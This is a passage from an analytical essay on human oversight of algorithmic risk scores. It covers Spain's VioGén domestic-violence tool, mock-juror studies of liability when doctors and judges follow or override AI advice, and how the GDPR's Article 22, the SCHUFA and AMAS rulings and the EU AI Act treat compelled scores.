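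Its own attempt to predict homicide shows the difficulty. In 2019 it added a second calculation, the H scale, which checks cases that the main form has rated medium or below for signs of lethal violence and automatically raises the rating of some. Eticas reports its specificity as 0.60, meaning that it wrongly flags 40 percent of the women who are not later killed. (The audit gives the sensitivity as .084, probably a misprint for 0.84, because the lower value would be worse than guessing.) Among 100,000 women, about 30 of whom will be killed, a scale with those properties would flag 25 of the 30 and about 40,000 others, more than any police force could guard. About one in 1,600 of the flagged women would be killed.

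### What the validation studies measured

Repeat violence of any kind is much more common than homicide, so it is a better test of the score. The developers built the 2016 form using data on 3,907 women who had reported violence between late September and the start of December 2015, and followed them until the end of April 2016. They fitted the weights on 60 percent of the cases and tested them on the other 40 percent.

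AlgorithmWatch reports that a 2017 study of VioGén found an AUC between 0.658 and 0.8. The study was by the psychologist Juan José López Ossorio, who runs the ministry's research on VioGén, and his team. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who suffers another attack has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who does not. At 0.658 the form ranks about a third of such pairs wrongly, and at 0.8 about a fifth. AlgorithmWatch concludes that VioGén works, which the upper figure supports better than the lower one. At the lower figure, an officer has a lot of room to improve on the score.

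According to ministry figures in The New York Times, about 8 percent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. The two levels are in the right order, but one in seven is a lot for a level called low. Officers are supposed to identify these women and override the score upward, though we can't tell from the figures how many of them showed any sign of danger when they were assessed.

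Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the system. Eticas points out that most studies of VioGén are by researchers who helped to develop it. The ministry did not take up Eticas's offer of a free, confidential audit in 2018, so Eticas worked from interviews and public records. López Ossorio dismissed the result, asking the BBC, "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" His objection is reasonable as far as the statistics go, since the audit had no risk scores for individual victims and counted a killing as a false negative if the woman had reported her partner but had no police protection. However, the ministry controls the data that Eticas lacked.

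The ministry's main argument is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent since 2007. That is a large improvement, but the form was introduced together with patrols, follow-up calls and a new body of law, and the two percentages don't show how much of the fall is due to the form. They also don't show whether officers raised the risk level in the right cases, and neither does an AUC, which measures how well the form ranks cases. To test the officers' decisions, the ministry could compare women whose levels were raised with women who had the same points but whose levels were left unchanged, allowing for the extra protection that the first group received.

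### When the officer knows only what the form knows

On 11 January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack at their home near Madrid. An officer went through VioGén's 35 questions with her. Police noted in a report that she was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. VioGén rated her risk as "low", and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later her husband killed her. The New York Times found that police had not interviewed the neighbours, who had heard her screams, or the staff at her children's school, who said they had seen signs of trouble.

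It is hard to call this deference to a computer, because the officer had little to check the score against. Both the score and the officer's own impression rested largely on one short conversation with an exhausted woman. Allegheny's screeners corrected wrong scores because they could read the records that the calculation had misread. A Spanish officer who relies on the interview has no second source, so if the woman leaves something out, the omission distorts both the score and the officer's judgment.

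A woman whom The New York Times calls Luz scored low several times because she was afraid and ashamed to tell everything to village police, some of whom she knew. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her level rose to extreme. Her case shows how much the level can depend on who asks and when. More than 80 percent of the women in the Eticas interviews described problems with the questionnaire, including ambiguous questions and having to answer in a state of shock. The sample was small and came through a survivors' organisation, so the percentage may not hold more widely.

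The 2025 instruction tells officers to check what the woman says against other sources, including witnesses, relatives and documents, and to mark as few indicators as possible "unknown". If officers have time for this, it will improve their judgment as well as the score. A commander in Seville told The New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive there every day.

Judges can check the risk score and depart from it in either direction. A judge in Málaga told the BBC that she sometimes grants restraining orders to women scored at negligible or low risk, and sometimes finds no danger in cases scored medium or high. But in 2016 a judge near Seville refused an order to Stefany González Escarraman, who came to court with a swollen black eye, citing her negligible risk score and her husband's clean record. Her husband killed her about a month later. The police report sent to judges now shows how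 the officer marked every indicator, so they can at least see the basis for the risk level.

### The 2025 revision

The revised system, VioGén 2, no longer has a negligible level. According to the instruction, the old label was hard to reconcile with the serious attacks that sometimes followed it. Every woman now starts at low, which the ministry defines as the risk of an average victim, not an average woman in the general population. The change is partly in name, since the first measure listed for low-risk women is still the same guidance and assistance as for any other citizen. But the list also requires contact with the woman and a permanent police telephone number.

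The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that officers must also enter more information about each victim, which officials expect to make the predictions more accurate. They described the revision as a long-planned update, not a response to the newspaper's investigation. Police must now tell a woman her risk level and the main indicators behind it, in a way that leaves a legal record. In the Eticas interviews, 35 percent of the women had not learned their level. A woman who is told that her level is low, and why, can act as a second check on the form by objecting if the officer missed something.

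The instruction also gives police 15 days to carry out the first review of any case rated medium risk or above. The BBC's report concerns Lina, whom police in Benalmádena rated medium risk in January 2025, when the protocol called for a follow-up within 30 days. She died three weeks later in a fire that her former partner had allegedly started. Under the new limit, police would have had to reassess her before then.

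The revision will make the old comparisons harder to repeat. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025), with figures to 31 October, already uses the four new levels, and a woman who would once have scored negligible now counts as low risk. Because the low-risk group now includes the safest cases, the share of women in it who are attacked again could fall even if the form predicts no better than before.

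## Who is blamed when a score is followed or overridden

The threshold model reduces blame to two numbers, *F* for a mistake made by following a score and *D* for one made by overriding it. In practice, blame has several sources. A court can award damages, a professional body can suspend a licence, an employer can discipline or dismiss, and voters or the press can condemn whoever made the decision. An overseer's job mostly determines which of these they have reason to fear.

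| | Judges | Public employees | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | Immune in the US for their judicial decisions | Depends on the country and the job | Malpractice suits |
| Professional discipline | Suspension or removal | Mainly in licensed occupations | Medical boards; loss of the licence to handle controlled drugs |
| Employer sanction | Reappointment, where judges are not elected | Supervisors, who can often see each override | Hospital rules |
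| Public blame | Elections, press coverage | Press coverage after a death | Little, outside notorious cases |

A Kentucky judge who releases the wrong person pays no damages, so following a recommendation can protect only the judge's reputation. Polish clerks were unknown to the public and had more reason to worry about their supervisors than about public opinion. American doctors risk having to pay damages and losing their licences.

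Public anger can lead to professional discipline. In August 2025 Iryna Zarutska, a 23-year-old Ukrainian refugee, died in an attack on Charlotte's light rail. The Washington Times' *House GOP seeks removal North Carolina judge released murder suspect* describes a letter in which House Republicans called for the removal of Stokes, a magistrate who had earlier released the man now charged with the murder. The man had been arrested at least 14 times since 2011, and the House Republicans complained that Stokes had let him go on "nothing more than his written promise to appear".

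North Carolina then passed a law named after Zarutska. *2025 Legislation* (Hart, 2025), a memo to the state's court officials, explains that from December 1, 2025 they can no longer release anyone on a written promise and must consider a criminal history report. If the charge is a violent offence, or the defendant has three or more recent convictions, they must also explain in writing why the conditions of release are appropriate. A magistrate who leaves out the explanation risks suspension or removal. The law requires officials to consult a record, not a score, but it shows how discipline can apply to only one of an official's choices. A magistrate who keeps the defendant in jail sets no conditions of release, so seems to have nothing to explain.

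### How a score becomes part of the standard of care

To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient must show that the doctor departed from what an average, competent doctor in the same field would have done, and that this departure probably caused the injury. Expert witnesses tell the jury what competent practice is. If most doctors in a field consult a score, consulting it can become part of that standard.

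Courts can also demand a precaution before it is common. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), trace this power to the case of the T.J. Hooper, a tugboat that put to sea in 1928 without a working radio to receive storm warnings. Some coastal tugs carried radios and some did not. Judge Learned Hand ruled that sailing without one was negligent anyway, because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. A later opinion by Hand gave rise to a formula. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

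*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the reduction in the chance of harm, and *L* is the size of the harm. Courts were slower to reason this way about medicine. Doctors could long defend themselves by showing that they had done what was usual in their own community, but that protection has weakened.

Under the formula, looking at a score and following it are separate precautions, so a doctor can be negligent for not looking at a score but reasonable in not following it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database search takes five dollars' worth of a doctor's time and that one search in 20,000 prevents an injury costing $500,000. *P* × *L* is then $25, which is more than the $5 search, so skipping it is negligent. Now suppose that only 2 in 100 high scores are right. A doctor who refuses every patient with a high score makes 98 needless refusals for every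 2 justified ones, which is worthwhile only if a justified refusal prevents at least 49 times as much harm as a needless one causes.

When the law requires doctors to consult a risk score, it settles whether they should have looked at it, and it makes the score likely to be on record if a patient sues.

### Whether liability makes doctors rely too much on machines

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau expect the law to eventually require doctors to follow the machine as well. Their argument concerns machine learning, especially neural networks, not the checklists that many courts use. Once a system diagnoses a condition better than doctors do, they argue, courts will make its use the standard of care, and hospitals and insurers will insist on it. A doctor who overrides the system will be taking "a terrible malpractice risk", because it has the better record. Hospitals will then need fewer specialists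 and train fewer. The databases that later systems learn from will fill up with machine diagnoses, and too few experts will remain to notice errors in them. Froomkin and colleagues would prevent this by writing meaningful human participation into the standard of care, though they accept that this would be expensive.

The argument depends first on the machine being better, which Froomkin and colleagues define as making fewer errors of one kind (missed disease or false alarms) and no more of the other. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) tested AI services that did not meet that standard for bleeding in the brain. They found 95.9 percent of the bleeds, against 98.9 percent for the radiologists, and raised false alarms on 12.65 percent of scans without a bleed, against 0.17 percent. The AI caught all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed, and the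 radiologists caught all 45 that the AI missed. AI is improving quickly, so the ranking may not last. But as long as each catches the other's errors, the combination is better than either alone, and Froomkin and colleagues agree that it should then be the standard of care.

A machine can be worth overriding even if it is more accurate than the doctor on average. Suppose the machine is right in 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the doctor is right in 900, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 140 cases, and the doctor will be right in 45 of those. If the doctor overrides the machine every time they disagree, the number of correct decisions falls from 950 to 900, but if the doctor overrides it only in the 30 clearest cases and is right in 25 of them, the number rises to 970. The machine's better average is therefore poor evidence that a particular override was careless, though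 a jury may treat it as good evidence.

Legal scholars also disagree about where the law is heading. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that a duty to rely on AI arises only if an institution has endorsed the system and the doctor can learn enough about it to make an informed judgment. Under that rule, doctors would have no duty to rely on a secret formula, even one with a good record. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports the opposite worry from Froomkin's, that because the law protects doctors who give standard care, the safest way for them to use AI is to confirm what they already planned to do.

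There is little direct evidence that liability makes doctors defer to AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), 33 of 65 respondents said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and only 2 said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Reported trust may not match behavior, though. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found that very experienced readers resisted false AI findings, but that these findings strongly influenced inexperienced readers, who also recommended more follow-up examinations. Fear of a lawsuit could explain the extra examinations, but so could trust in the AI.

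### Mock jurors and treatment advice

It is easier to test whether jurors punish a doctor for overriding. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed comprehension checks. Each person read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer in a hospital that routinely used an AI system to recommend drug doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means less risk of liability.

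Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included 248 German physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. The mean ratings are easiest to compare when arranged by the dose the patient received.

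| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.06 | 5.31 |

(The article prints 60.07 for the third figure in the last row, but its other statistics imply about 6.06.)

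In 2020, going against the AI lowered the doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the patient received. Giving the unusual dose lowered it by only 0.68 points, so jurors cared more about whether the doctor had agreed with the machine than about whether the treatment was standard. This contradicts the theory that doctors are safest if they stick to standard care. A doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose was rated slightly lower than one who accepted the advice.

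By 2023 the American penalty for disagreeing with the AI had fallen to 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. Tacconelli and colleagues treat their result as a successful replication, and the four ratings are in the same order as before. But the size of the penalty matters for judging how strongly liability pushes doctors to defer. Changing attitudes to AI may not explain the whole fall, because the wording of the question also changed slightly. German physicians clearly penalized disagreement only when the doctor gave the high dose, and German adults only when the doctor gave the standard one.

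The threshold model can use the American ratings if a rating's distance below 7 is treated as blame. When the AI recommended the standard dose in 2020, *F* was 1.23 and *D* was 3.13, so with no extra paperwork, a doctor who cared only about blame would override the advice if at least 72 percent sure it was wrong. With the 2023 ratings, the threshold is 59 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because a point on a rating scale is not a sum of money, but they suggest a moderate incentive to follow ordinary advice. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is very confident that the advice will hurt the patient should still reject it, since avoiding the harm also avoids the lawsuit.

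### Radiologists who missed what AI had flagged

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a starker disagreement, in which AI finds an abnormality and the radiologist does not. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in a suit against a radiologist, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Of these, 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the story. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share in each version who sided with the plaintiff.

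| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share of jurors siding with the plaintiff rose by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 13 for the cancer. When the AI had agreed with the radiologist, this gave the radiologist no statistically significant protection unless jurors also learned how rarely the AI's all-clears were wrong. Telling jurors that half of the AI's flags were false alarms removed the extra blame for the missed bleed. In the cancer case, it lowered the share siding with the plaintiff by 5.6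 points, which is small enough to be chance.

For a radiologist looking at a flag, the 72.9 percent measures *D*, the blame for wrongly overriding it. The experiment did not measure *F*, the blame for accepting a false alarm, but it is probably much smaller, because an unnecessary extra scan seldom leads to a lawsuit. A radiologist who mainly wanted to avoid being sued would therefore defer to the machine on doubtful flags but feel free to override doubtful all-clears, which would lead to more treatment and follow-up.

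In a follow-up study by the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already on view, 74.7 percent sided with the plaintiff. When the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9 percent did. The mistake was the same in both versions, but evidence of an independent opinion made the radiologist look less careless. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would also help if the AI had missed the bleed.

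### What mock jurors cannot show

Participants in these studies read a short scenario online and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, see the doctor questioned, and argue with one another before they decide. A good expert witness could quickly explain why a flag was easy to discount. Most malpractice claims also settle before a jury hears them, though lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. The patient in these scenarios has always been injured, so the experiments can't show how often an override leads to a lawsuit.

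The doctors in the stories had no legal duty to consult the AI. Their hospital had adopted it, or they used it without any stated requirement. A statute might make jurors harsher, because a doctor who overrides a score that the law required them to consult can seem to have ignored an official warning. It might instead make jurors more forgiving if the judge explains that the legislature deliberately left the decision to the doctor. Neither experiment tested this.

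A risk score also differs from an AI's finding on a scan, because anyone can look at the scan again to see whether the bleed was there. If a patient with an overdose score of 650 later overdoses, the score seems to have been right, even if most patients with that score come to no harm. To judge the doctor fairly, jurors would need to know how often patients with high scores overdose, and the brain bleed results suggest that such figures can change jurors' minds.

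### Judges and public blame

Surveys on how the public evaluates a judge's decision give different results. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy described a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Some participants read that an algorithm had recommended probation, some that it had recommended prison, and some that the judge had decided without advice. In other versions, the advice came from a probation officer, or from both the officer and the algorithm. The first study pooled two representative American samples of 923 and 1,842 people.

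Participants blamed the judge about 6 percent more for overriding the algorithm, and about 9 percent more for following it, than for deciding alone. If voters reacted as jurors do, overriding would have drawn the most blame. The differences in blame were small, and advice had no effect on whether people said they would vote for the judge. A second study, with a new sample, found no significant difference in average blame between a judge advised by an algorithm and one who decided alone. People who trusted experts tended to blame the judge more for overriding the algorithm, while those who thought the judge had handed over the decision blamed the judge more for following it.

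These results are evidence against the idea that a recommendation protects judges from public blame. But judges may still fear being blamed for ignoring a warning, because a campaign advertisement about it is more vivid than a survey question and they can't be sure how voters will react. The experiment also didn't test the kind of protection that the legislature gave Kentucky's judges. The judge in the survey followed an algorithm designed by "computer scientists and criminal justice experts", so no elected body shared the blame.

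The experiments in *The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it* found that AI can reduce blame. Participants read about biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and health care. They held the person less responsible if an AI had contributed, by about as much as if a human adviser had. The results may differ from those of Ozer and colleagues because the mistakes were of a different kind. People can easily imagine that a biased decision came from the machine, but the decision to let a drunk driver go free was clearly the judge's own.

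### When a plaintiff blames the maker of the tool

A victim's family that cannot recover damages from the judge may sue the score's developer instead. June Rodgers sued the foundation that developed New Jersey's Public Safety Assessment under the state's product liability law, which can make manufacturers pay for harm from a defective product without proof of negligence. According to the complaint, police had arrested Jules Black, the man accused of killing Rodgers's son, for possessing a firearm as a felon, and a court released Black the next day because of a low score. Rodgers alleged, among other defects, that the tool did not count firearm possession as a sign of risk.

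In *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed the claim. It held that the tool was information and guidance, which the First Amendment protects as speech, rather than a product. It added that Rodgers had not plausibly shown that the tool caused the death, because the judge who used it had to consider many other facts and had "complete discretion to reject the recommendation".

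In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit Court of Appeals agreed that the tool was not a product, so it did not rule on causation. It reasoned that the foundation did not distribute the tool commercially and that a formula is neither a physical object nor much like one. The first reason would not help a company that sells its scores, such as Bamboo Health. The second might, but the opinion is non-precedential, so it does not bind later courts.

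The trial court's point about causation matters most for oversight. If other courts accept it, the overseer's power to override protects the maker of the tool, whether or not the overseer uses that power. A maker then has good reason to stress that a human makes the final decision, as Bamboo does, and less reason to find out whether that human can recognize a bad score. In New Jersey the judge was immune and the maker was not liable, so neither owed the family anything, even if both had made a mistake. A doctor who follows a bad score has no such immunity, and could be the only person a patient can successfully sue.

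### Protection for checking and protection for disagreeing

Much of overseers' legal protection depends on following a procedure. A doctor who searches Kentucky's prescription database has met the duty to check it, whatever they then prescribe. A North Carolina magistrate who writes the required findings avoids one ground for removal, even if the reasons are poor. Virginia's judges can reject a risk recommendation and still count as complying with the guidelines when legislators consider their reappointment. That rule protects thoughtless overrides as much as careful ones, as does judges' immunity from damages.

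None of these rules protects people specifically for having good reasons to override a score. Ordinary negligence law comes closer, since a doctor who rejects a score for reasons that a competent colleague would accept has not been negligent. But the doctor may need to go through a lawsuit to establish this, and jurors may find the decision less reasonable because it went against a machine's recommendation. A law that expressly protected reasoned overrides would have to be clear enough for the doctor to rely on it before making the decision.

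## What laws on human oversight require, and how they apply to compelled scores

Many laws depend on overseers to reject a score when they have good reason to, even if nothing protects overseers who do. Green collected 41 such policies from around the world: 23 enacted or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about the disputed risk tools used in American criminal courts and in Allegheny County.

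### What 41 policies ask of the overseer

Green sorts the policies into three groups, from the least demanding to the most.

| What the policy requires | Policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions, or rights for the people they affect | 20 | The EU's main privacy law |
| A human with discretion | 14 | Canada's rule for federal decisions with a high impact |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

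No policy in the last group defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three recurring elements. The overseer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all relevant information. These elements cover the power and information that oversight needs, but not the willingness to use them. A clerk who has the authority to override the score, understands it and has read the whole file satisfies all three, even if overriding it would cost the clerk a bonus.

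In Green's view, the evidence is against all three approaches. A ban on solely automated decisions changes nothing in courts and child welfare offices, where a person already decides. Elsewhere it gives agencies a reason to add somebody who approves whatever the software produces. Giving that person real discretion helps little, because people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases and also accept bad advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. The extra requirements for meaningful oversight do not solve the problem either. In experiments, explanations have made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and automation bias has persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to check the system.

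Green also argues that oversight requirements do harm, because they make flawed tools look safe and shift blame to the people who use the tools. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence. Blame shifted in Detroit after police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, said that the technology had not failed and blamed sloppy investigative work.

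Green would therefore require an agency to show in a written report, before adopting an algorithm, that the decision is suitable for one, that the algorithm is reliable, and that people can oversee it in practice. The evidence would come from experiments, usually with lay people first and then with the staff who will use the tool. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's approval.

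Under this proposal, the algorithm's role depends on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how far the algorithm can be trusted. An unreliable algorithm should not be used for decisions that need a lot of judgment. Routine decisions could be left almost entirely to a reliable one. In the cases between, humans would decide without the algorithm unless rigorous research showed that it helped them.

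The best reply to Green is that the quality of oversight varies too much for a general verdict. Green's own survey mentions Allegheny's screeners as an exception, and the Colorado child welfare teams and the best of the mid-Atlantic city's judges are others. Green also prefers unaided decisions until research proves a benefit, but this does harm where unaided staff overlook serious cases, as Allegheny's seem to have done before they had a score. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, and says that how much it would help is an open empirical question.

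This reply is a defence of some overseers but not of the policies, because none of the 41 requires an agency to test whether its staff can oversee a tool before they start using it.

### When producing the score is itself the decision

The best-known rule in Green's first group is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when the person has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. The article does not depend on how sophisticated the software is, so it can apply to a computerized checklist as well as to a neural network.

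A duty to consult seems to avoid Article 22, because a person makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this much less certain in December 2023 with its judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*. OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

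The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The CJEU reasoned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency could say it had decided nothing and so owed no explanation, while the bank generally could not explain a score it had not calculated. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

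After this ruling, a court has to ask how much a decision depends on the score, as well as whether a human makes the final decision. Override rates are the obvious evidence. Green cites guidance from European data protection authorities and the UK's regulator warning that a decision may count as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. The Polish job centres would have had trouble meeting that test, since early statistics showed clerks changing 0.58 percent of profiles.

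But people can agree with a score without depending on it. In a hypothetical example, staff at each of two job centres accept 97 of every 100 categories that the software proposes. Without the score, staff at the first would have chosen the same category in 95 of those cases, and staff at the second in only 60. The score changed at least 2 decisions at the first centre and at least 37 at the second, although their override rates are identical. A better test would compare decisions made with and without the score, as the Dane County trial did. The CJEU did not have to say how courts should measure dependence, because it could rely on the German court's finding about banks.

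Poland's ministry might also have argued that its profiles were not solely automated, because clerks entered 16 of the 24 answers. SCHUFA's score involved no comparable human judgment. The argument would have been stronger in offices where clerks chose answers to produce the profile they wanted, but a ministry would be unlikely to want to rely on that kind of oversight in court.

### The exception for decisions authorised by law

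If a compelled score counts as an automated decision, a government will probably rely on the exception for decisions that the law authorises. The CJEU held that the authorising law must itself contain safeguards, including sound statistical methods, measures to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors, and protection against discrimination. The person must also have at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. A score that uses health data needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

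A legislature that wants to keep humans in charge can easily fail this test. Suppose it passes a statute that requires staff to consult a score but leaves the decision to them. The legislature does not think it is authorising automated decisions, so it leaves out the safeguards they need. If staff then follow the score almost every time, a court may treat the score as the decision, which would be unlawful because the statute neither authorises it nor contains those safeguards. A legislature that openly allowed automated decisions, and gave people a way to contest them, would be in a stronger position.

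Poland's 2014 act would probably have failed, because it did not mention a score or give people a separate appeal against a profile. Parliament had abolished profiling before the SCHUFA ruling, so no court had to decide the question.

Police scores such as VioGén's mostly fall under a separate EU directive on law enforcement. Green notes that the directive contains restrictions similar to those in Article 22, so the SCHUFA reasoning could extend to police. The ruling is only about the GDPR, however.

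### Austria's job seeker score

Austrian courts have already applied the SCHUFA ruling to a planned duty to consult a score. Austria's public employment service developed AMAS, a statistical model, to calculate the probability that a job seeker would work a certain number of days within a set period. Its inputs included age, sex, education, health limitations, care duties and previous career. They did not include motivation, addiction, debt or housing, which an adviser could learn about in an interview. The model sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects. From January 2021, advisers would have had to use the result, discuss it with the job seeker and then make the final decision.

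In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the use of the system from its planned start date unless the employment service had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority later argued that, with shorter appointments, advisers might routinely adopt the computed value. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020 because advisers had the final say. The court treated the risk of routine acceptance as a separate question about whether the service enforced its own rules.

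Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, disagreed two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. It held in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) that an adviser's final say does not take a score outside Article 22, since the lender in the German case also had the final say. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on AMAS, but they did not rule out that it was decisive. The lower court had not established what else advisers would consider or how much weight they would give it, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back. It added that the employment service's statute plainly contained no provision that met the exception, but left open whether another legal basis existed.

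On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the employment service. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the court found that advisers always interviewed the job seeker first and were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the computed value. Their training covered facts that the score left out. They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague to check any they doubted. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and the service monitored changes so it could intervene if advisers routinely accepted the score.

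Austria's monitoring was likely to draw attention to advisers who never changed anything, whereas Poland's on-screen warning that changes were recorded gave cautious clerks a reason to leave the profile alone. In the threshold model, the Polish log raises *D*, the blame for overriding, while the Austrian monitoring raises *F*, the blame for following. Austrian-style monitoring could go too far if advisers began making needless changes to look independent.

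The compulsory version of AMAS never took effect, so the court was judging the system's design more than its results. It saw no indication that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite the service's guidelines and controls. The record of Poland's clerks suggests that this finding is a weak basis for predicting what advisers would do in short appointments if they actually had to consult the system.

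The ruling may never be tested in practice. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. But VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had to delete all of the AMAS data and that the project is "definitively dead".

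The European Commission has meanwhile proposed changing Article 22 itself, in a plan that the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates to 19 November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the plan would stop treating automated decisions as prohibited with limited exceptions. EDRi's later article, *The Digital Omnibus*, reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text dropped the change. If legislators did replace the prohibition with a general permission, a compelled score could be lawful even if staff almost always followed it.

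### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act is more specific than the GDPR about what overseers must be able to do, but its main oversight rules, which cover high-risk systems, do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the new date covers most of the obligations in Chapter III, which contains Articles 14 and 26 on oversight. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems already in use into compliance.

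The Act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that help police assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which is what VioGén does. It also includes tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

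The AI Act also covers a tool only if it is an AI system, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Poland's points checklist, most of which civil servants wrote, would probably have fallen outside the Act. VioGén is harder to classify, because its developers fitted the weights to past cases but the calculation does not change with use. Some of the scores that constrain staff most could fall outside the Act because they are so simple, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still apply to them.

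Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and stop the system. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

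These articles leave a lot open. Suppose a national rule requires job centre clerks to consult a score before deciding what help a person will get. They can accept the proposed category with one click. To change it, they must write a page of reasons and get a supervisor's signature, and each change counts against them in their annual appraisal. The software comes with a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button.

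| Requirement | Does the arrangement comply? |
|---|---|
| Understanding the system | Yes, if the manual is good |
| Awareness of automation bias | Yes, through the warning and training |
| Ability to override | Formally yes |
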